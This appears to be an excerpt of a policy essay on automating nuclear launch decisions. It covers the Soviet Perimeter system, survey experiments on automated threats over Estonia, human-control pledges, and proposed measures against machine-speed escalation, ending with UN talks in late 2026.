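Accounts differ on how much the people in the bunker decided. Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. Yarynich insisted that the officers could launch but did not have to. Viktor Surikov, a Soviet missile engineer, said that he and his staff had designed a fully automatic trigger, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it. His interview is in a Pentagon-commissioned study by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*.

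Surikov's account supports Yarynich, who also said that the high command had turned down several fully automatic designs. Soviet commanders most likely considered removing people altogether and decided against it. But the evidence is thin, consisting mainly of a few men's memories of a secret programme. The officers' freedom to refuse may also have meant little in practice, because they would have been alone underground, with every sign that their country had been destroyed. When Thompson asked Yarynich whether he would have launched, he said he didn't know.

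Perimeter's current condition is also uncertain. Thompson reported in 2009 that it was still in service. A later Russian news report, translated in Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*, said it had been modernised.

### Proposals for an American dead hand

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States needs a similar system. They worried that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and other new weapons could destroy American command systems before a president had time to respond. The best argument for their proposal is that guaranteed retaliation gives an enemy less reason to attack first.

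The United States has had other ways to retaliate without its leaders. According to Thompson, from 1961 to 1990 it always kept an aircraft in the air whose crew could order a launch if the command posts on the ground were destroyed. Blair wrote that American commanders also had authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Under these arrangements, an officer might have launched without good reason, but a person could still question the evidence. The United States also built command missiles and explosion sensors, but never joined them into an automatic system because it feared an accident.

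Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, reply to Lowther and McGiffin that an automated system could malfunction or be hacked. They would rather strengthen the forces that can retaliate after an attack. This seems the better remedy, since a country with secure forces can wait before responding.

### The Estonia experiments

Perimeter was built for retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain to test whether an aggressor could use automation to make a nuclear threat more effective. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin then threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

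In one version, the order to launch would go through the Russian military as usual. In the other, Putin announces that artificial intelligence will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and, in the automated version, that the system was on.

Each member of the public read one version. The first survey stated that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision, but the later ones left this out to make the contrast less stark. Because there were few members of parliament (MPs), each read both versions, in random order.

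| Participants | Estimated chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Support for crossing the line | Estimated chance of accidental use if NATO holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower with automation | More than 13 points higher with automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | No significant difference | Higher with automation |
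| 117 MPs, October 2024 | About 39% in both versions | About 9 points lower with automation | No significant difference |

In the first survey, 20% of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9% of the others. Even so, between 42% and 47% supported crossing it, depending on the version. Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest".

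The MPs' answers don't fit the theory well. Automation was supposed to strengthen the threat by making it more believable, but the MPs found both threats equally believable and were still less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system, or thought an automated threat would give them a better excuse for backing down. The survey tested neither explanation. The drop in willingness is also equivalent to only about ten MPs.

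An MP who took the description literally should have put the chance of a launch close to 100%, rather than 39%, because the system was on and would respond automatically. Many MPs must have expected the system to fail or Putin to switch it off. Schelling predicted this doubt, and it persisted even though the scenario said that intelligence agencies had confirmed the threat.

Among the public, automation increased the perceived danger of crossing Putin's line by about 12 points, but it also increased the perceived danger of holding back by about 13. A government that compared the two risks would therefore have no more reason to hold back than before. Some participants may have hoped that holding back would end the crisis, and with it the danger of an accident. Others may have just been more frightened.

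The experiments therefore support automated threats only in limited circumstances, where the threat was explicit, the red line was clear, and the target had good intelligence that the machine was on. The public found the automated threat more believable under these conditions, but the MPs did not.

The surveys can't show what a British government would do in a real crisis. The participants lost nothing by backing down, and they had no allies to consult and no chance to negotiate. Most MPs are not nuclear experts and would not make the decision. The surveys also covered only the target's side, so they provide no evidence that Putin or anyone else would be willing to hand the launch decision to an automated system. Russia has not made the kind of public commitment to human control that some other nuclear powers have, but Singer's doubt that any leader would give up the decision applies here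 too.

### Making the enemy believe in the machine

An automated threat can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter so secret that its own chief arms negotiator hadn't heard of it, and Thompson found no evidence that senior officials in the Reagan administration had either. American intelligence tracked the missiles in the 1984 test, but the launches appeared to be part of an ordinary exercise. Perimeter could still reassure Soviet leaders that they could wait before retaliating.

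An enemy would want proof that an announced system is real, but Schwartz and Horowitz point out that no state would share the source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. If automated threats work, governments also have a reason to claim systems they don't have. A public test or intercepted messages might make the claim more convincing. The state may not need absolute proof, since even a modest chance that the system is real could worry an enemy.

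An off switch makes the machine safer because the leader can cancel a mistaken launch, but it weakens the threat because an enemy who knows about the switch can expect the leader to use it. A government might try to keep a secret off switch while claiming there is none, but the 39% figure suggests that many people would suspect one.

### When both sides bind themselves

Automation is most attractive to a government that expects its rival to keep control and give way. Suppose that if only one state binds itself, it gains 10 and its rival loses 10. If both bind themselves to incompatible demands, each loses 1,000. If neither does, neither gains nor loses. A state then benefits from binding itself only if the chance that its rival has already done so is below 1%. If the rival's machine is secret, the state could easily believe that the chance is zero.

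Schelling illustrated this danger with two people who bargain by post, each of whom can sign an irrevocable final offer. If each signs before receiving the other's letter, they are stuck with incompatible positions. In the Estonian scenario, Russia might program its system to launch if NATO attacks its troops, while NATO programs its own to attack those troops if they are still there at noon. Each threat might have worked against a government that could still choose, but with both in place, a nuclear war starts at noon unless the Russian troops leave first.

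Two systems that only retaliate are less dangerous, because both stay inactive as long as neither side attacks. The danger then comes from false alarms. Suppose each side has a 1% chance per year of a serious false alarm, and its officers would dismiss 99 in 100 of them. Over ten years, the chance that either side launches by mistake is about 0.2%. Without the officers, it rises to about 18%. After a mistaken launch, the other side's machine would respond to a real attack, as its designers intended, even if the first government already knew that its machine had made a mistake.

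The danger of an automated nuclear system depends largely on what triggers it. Perimeter required nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the General Staff, which are much harder to mistake than a distant missile launch. The system in the Estonian scenario would respond to the deployment of strike aircraft, so a NATO training flight could start a nuclear war.

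## Measures to slow or stop machine-speed escalation

Officers who can dismiss a false alarm greatly reduce the risk of a mistaken launch, but only if their government keeps them in the process. Several nuclear-armed states have promised to do so, and this safeguard against a flash war has the widest support. These promises mainly cover a leader's final decision on whether to launch. Other proposals would apply earlier, to the warnings and advice leaders receive and to how quickly the two sides react to each other.

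### Promises about the launch decision

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Scharre and Depp, who had argued for such a commitment from China, call it a valuable first step.

The American defence act for fiscal 2025 became law the following month. Section 1638 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. As a statement of policy, it sets no penalty and bans no particular software.

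The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* contains the broadest demand. Mexico proposed it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The resolution also quotes affirmations by the nuclear-armed states China, the United States, France and the United Kingdom. These commitments share the label "human control", but their wording differs.

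| Commitment | What people must control |
|---|---|
| American policy, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end nuclear use |
| France and the United Kingdom | All actions critical to informing and carrying out "sovereign decisions" |
| China and the United States, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | The steps that carry out a president's decision |
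| General Assembly, December 2025 | The whole nuclear command, control and communications system |

The agreement with China is much narrower than existing US policy because it does not cover the information that leads to a decision.

The Assembly adopted its resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Six of the votes against came from nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three came from Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from the Singapore research school RSIS, reports that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, which did not vote against it, must have abstained.

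Three of the four governments that had promised human control voted against a resolution demanding it. They may have objected to its scope, since it covers the whole command system and urges governments to publish how they keep people in control. In *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, Klare (2025) quotes an American explanation of a different vote, on a resolution about military AI in general. The American delegation feared that this broader resolution would lead towards "a global governance regime". The United States had supported a similar text the year before.

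Assembly resolutions don't bind states, and nobody outside a government can check whether its launch software requires a person's approval. The promises still have some value because a leader who announced an automatic launch system like the one in the Estonia experiments would be openly breaking one, and a country's own legislators and officers could hold their government to its promise.

### What human control would have to mean

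The main objection to these promises is that they cover only the final decision to use nuclear weapons and do not restrict automation in warning, advice or conventional operations. Every step in Johnson's 2022 Taiwan Strait scenario, for example, would comply with the agreement between Biden and Xi.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) asks what human control means if leaders rely on AI-produced assessments, or if AI has made events so fast that leaders need it to keep up. American nuclear forces already use AI for analysis. In March 2026, the head of Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). He was referring to their use in interpreting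 large streams of data, where a mistaken belief about an attack could begin.

Under an older, stricter understanding of the human in the loop, people verified and analysed the information from the command system and dealt with technical faults, as well as making the launch decision, according to the Arms Control Association. Kimball (*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, 2026) complains that governments today have no agreed definition of the term and no way to hold one another to account. He wants military officials to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, and independent auditors to check their safeguards.

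A definition that auditors could test might require that at least one person examine the original sensor data before seeing the software's conclusion and have the authority to stop the process. Officials did something similar when they looked at the intelligence behind the false report about a Chinese ship and called off the boarding.

Such a rule would limit how much extra time software could give the president. The few minutes that it could save in Blair's timetable are also when people examine the data.

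### Reviewing and separating the systems

Fail-safe reviews would look for faults long before a crisis. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes them as comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of how nuclear weapons could be used by accident, through a misunderstanding or without authorization. The United States carried out one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021.

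AI undermines some assumptions behind such reviews, including that engineers can test a system adequately and that it will then behave as designed. Few people are qualified to conduct them, because most developers of advanced AI don't understand nuclear operations and many nuclear officers don't understand AI. Software also changes quickly. If a military updated a program every month and reviewed it every five years, 59 of every 60 versions would go into service without a full review.

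A thorough review could have kept SPRS from gaining access to nuclear options. A review would be less useful against a spiral between two systems, because reviewers, like testers, can't see the enemy's system. They could still check whether their own system's responses are consistently a little stronger than the provocation.

The Arms Control Association wants governments to separate the systems that detect an attack from those that authorise a launch, so that a person has to transfer the result from one to the other. This would stop a false warning from automatically triggering launch preparations, though an officer could still pass on a false warning that looked real. The association also wants the Pentagon to keep the layers of human oversight in its old command systems when it replaces them, and to leave out software functions that the job doesn't require.

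Separating nuclear from conventional systems would address entanglement. If one set of satellites were used only to warn of nuclear attack and another to support regional missile defences, an enemy could disable the second set without affecting nuclear warning. But the United States would have to pay for both sets, and the enemy would have to believe that the nuclear-warning satellites had no conventional use.

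American planning is moving in the opposite direction. The Pentagon's programme to connect its conventional command networks includes integration with nuclear command, "where appropriate", as a main line of effort. In October 2024 the head of Strategic Command said AI could help integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities more effectively.

Governments could instead agree not to attack certain targets. India and Pakistan signed an agreement in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of these every year. The agreement covers places such as reactors and enrichment plants, but not missile bases or command posts. According to Kimball, India attacked infrastructure related to Pakistan's nuclear weapons during their 2025 war. Pakistan did not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so such attacks don't always lead to nuclear war, but one case is weak evidence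 of how often they would.

Independent sensors protect against a false alarm that nobody can disprove in time. A country can get some of this protection by requiring confirmation from two kinds of its own sensors, but a rival's data would be more independent. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a centre in Moscow where their officers would share missile-warning data, but they never opened it. Officers there could have told their counterparts within minutes that no missile had been launched. In a grave crisis, though, the side receiving that assurance would have to consider that it might be a lie.

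### Limits on weapons that act without approval

The Arms Control Association proposes binding rules that would require constant human oversight of autonomous weapons and make any weapon that lost radio contact shut down automatically. These rules would have stopped the drone swarm in "Operation Island Freedom".

The rule is unattractive to militaries because jamming is common in war. An enemy that jammed the radio link could switch off a whole fleet of drones, and one reason to make a drone autonomous is to let it keep working without a link. A narrower rule might allow a drone that lost its link to fly home, or to finish attacking a target that a person had already chosen, but not to choose a new one. The Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons included a similar requirement for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft.

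Governments could also limit the actions most likely to alarm an enemy while leaving alone fast defences such as a warship's automatic guns. Raising nuclear readiness or sending a bomber rarely has to happen within seconds, so waiting for a person to examine the reasons would do much less harm than delaying the guns. Kimball suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks" in command systems, which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. Deciding which actions to block would be hard, because American software might treat a bomber flight as conventional while Chinese officers saw a nuclear-capable aircraft approaching.

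### Rules for encounters, hotlines and logs

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement is a model for rules between rivals that don't trust each other. American and Soviet ships had been harassing each other for years and had collided several times. The two navies agreed not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other's ships, and to signal their intentions when manoeuvring nearby. Their officers also met every year to review incidents. The agreement didn't limit the size of either navy, which made it easier to accept.

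In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre proposed an equivalent of the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement for autonomous systems. It could specify how an uncrewed vessel should signal, how far it must stay from a crewed ship and what its owner should do if it malfunctions. Software can follow fixed rules about distance and right of way very consistently. Shared rules would also let the other side's software treat a known manoeuvre as routine and respond less forcefully.

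Such an agreement works only for states that sign it and want to avoid a clash. A captain under orders to intimidate another ship can break the rules deliberately, and so can a drone's programmer. An agreement between the United States and China would not cover the collision that begins Johnson's scenario, because the other vessel is Taiwanese and China does not treat Taiwan as a state it could sign such a treaty with.

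Hotlines would be used a little later, when a government has seen something alarming but doesn't know what it means. They help only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. Officials could agree in advance that a malfunction in an autonomous system requires a call, so that picking up the phone doesn't look like weakness. They would also need codes to prove that the voice on the line isn't a deepfake.

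Logs could make both measures more useful. If a drone strayed into foreign waters, its owner could share a record of its position, its orders and when it lost contact. Sharing the software's full reasoning would be harder, because an enemy could study it for weaknesses, but a limited record might still show that nobody had ordered the incursion. Governments would need to agree in peacetime on tamper-resistant recorders so that the other side could trust the record. Few governments would hand over such evidence during a battle, but it could help officers at a yearly meeting identify a recurring fault.

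### A trading halt without an exchange

Without a common authority like a stock exchange, a military pause would have to be something that each side imposed on itself.

The simple model of escalation suggests that one side might be able to stop an exchange by slowing its own replies. In the version where provocations fade, the exchange dies out if the wait between moves averages more than about 16 minutes. One side can therefore end it by waiting more than about 32 minutes before each reply, even if the other side replies instantly.

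This depends on the enemy reacting to events. If the enemy has already decided to attack, it will use the 32 minutes to do so. Suppose leaders put the chance of that at 30%, and think being attacked during the pause would do them 20 units more harm than if they had acted at once. The expected harm from pausing is then 30% × 20, or 6. If the enemy isn't planning an attack, suppose acting at once has a 20% chance of starting a war that does 100 units of harm. The expected harm from acting is 70% × 20% × 100, or 14, so they should pause. But if an attack during the pause would do 60 units more harm instead of 20, the expected harm from pausing rises to 18 and acting at once looks better.

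A pause is therefore an acceptable risk mainly for a government whose forces can survive an attack. It is also less risky if it applies only to some actions. In Johnson's scenario, the White House would have lost little by delaying the bomber flight for half an hour. China would have risked more by keeping its missile launchers in their bases, because moving them protects them.

A government could announce the delay beforehand, for example by promising not to change its nuclear alert level within an hour of a clash between uncrewed craft. The enemy would then have less reason to interpret silence as preparation for a strike, but it would also know how long it had before a response.

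A pause agreed by both sides would need a trigger that each could observe, and war has no shared measure like a share price. Both sides can see the loss of an uncrewed vessel, but they may not both see a cyberattack. A trigger that compares military activity with its recent average could miss a steady rise, because the average would rise too. The trading pause in Wang and Saxena's simulations failed in this way. Commanders who expected a pause might also rush to act before it began. A self-imposed delay on a few alarming actions therefore looks more workable than a general halt.

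### Giving up launch on warning

Ending launch on warning would remove the shortest deadline in the process. A state could do this by changing its policy and plans, or it could make a fast launch physically impossible, for instance by storing warheads away from their missiles. Kimball wants governments to move away from plans for prompt nuclear retaliation and to agree that the only purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack.

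Giving leaders longer to decide whether to retaliate would help them recognize a false alarm. An American president who waited half an hour after a warning of missiles from Russia would know whether any had exploded. The tape that caused the false alarm in 1979 and the chip that caused the one in 1980 could not have produced explosions. Longer deadlines would also reduce the appeal of warning software that is fast but untested.

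The United States could still retaliate after an attack that destroyed every one of its missile silos. The standard objection to waiting is that it exposes forces to destruction, but for the United States this concerns mainly the silo-based missiles. In 2025 it had about 400 of them, each with one warhead, and its submarines carried more than twice as many warheads.

The objection is much stronger for China, which depends more on its land-based missiles. China is building the means to launch on warning while reformers are urging the United States and Russia to give up the practice. American promises to wait might not persuade Beijing to do the same, because Beijing fears an American first strike. Limits on the American weapons that threaten Chinese missiles might do more.

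Waiting also requires that someone with launch authority survives and that communications still work. A government worried about this could give officers launch authority in advance or build something like Perimeter, but either step brings a risk of mistaken launch. If warheads have been removed from missiles, each side might hurry to put them back in a crisis, and the other could mistake this for preparation to attack. A change of policy avoids that race, but a rival can't verify the change.

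None of this would have directly changed the ending of Johnson's scenario, where launch on warning isn't what forces the president's decision.

### Where talks stand in late 2026

The United States, Russia and China are hardly discussing such measures. The United States suspended its strategic stability talks with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. In September Kimball wrote that the Trump administration had promised a new era of arms control but had not engaged constructively with either Russia or China. He urged Trump and Xi to open talks on nuclear risks and AI at their summit planned for that month.

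The UN has been more active in discussing the subject. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes an informal meeting in Geneva from 15 to 17 June, the first under UN auspices to consider military AI and international security. The 2025 resolution on nuclear command also put the subject on the General Assembly's agenda for the session that began in the autumn of 2026. RSIS considers this continuing forum useful despite the opposition of nuclear powers. ORF, an Indian think tank, is more doubtful in *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), citing rivalry between states and uneven commitments.

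Separate negotiations on autonomous weapons have produced a definition but no limits. Nearly 130 countries agreed in September on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Later, 163 states supported a General Assembly resolution on these weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. But Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that talks in Geneva ended on 21 November with an agreement to continue for two more years. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weak result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, and noted that the agreement left open whether future rules would be legally binding.

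These negotiations also deal mainly with the laws of war on the battlefield. A treaty could require a drone to distinguish soldiers from civilians and still allow it to attack a radar that serves nuclear forces.

At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine boycotted the conference, according to Lederer (2026), in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*.
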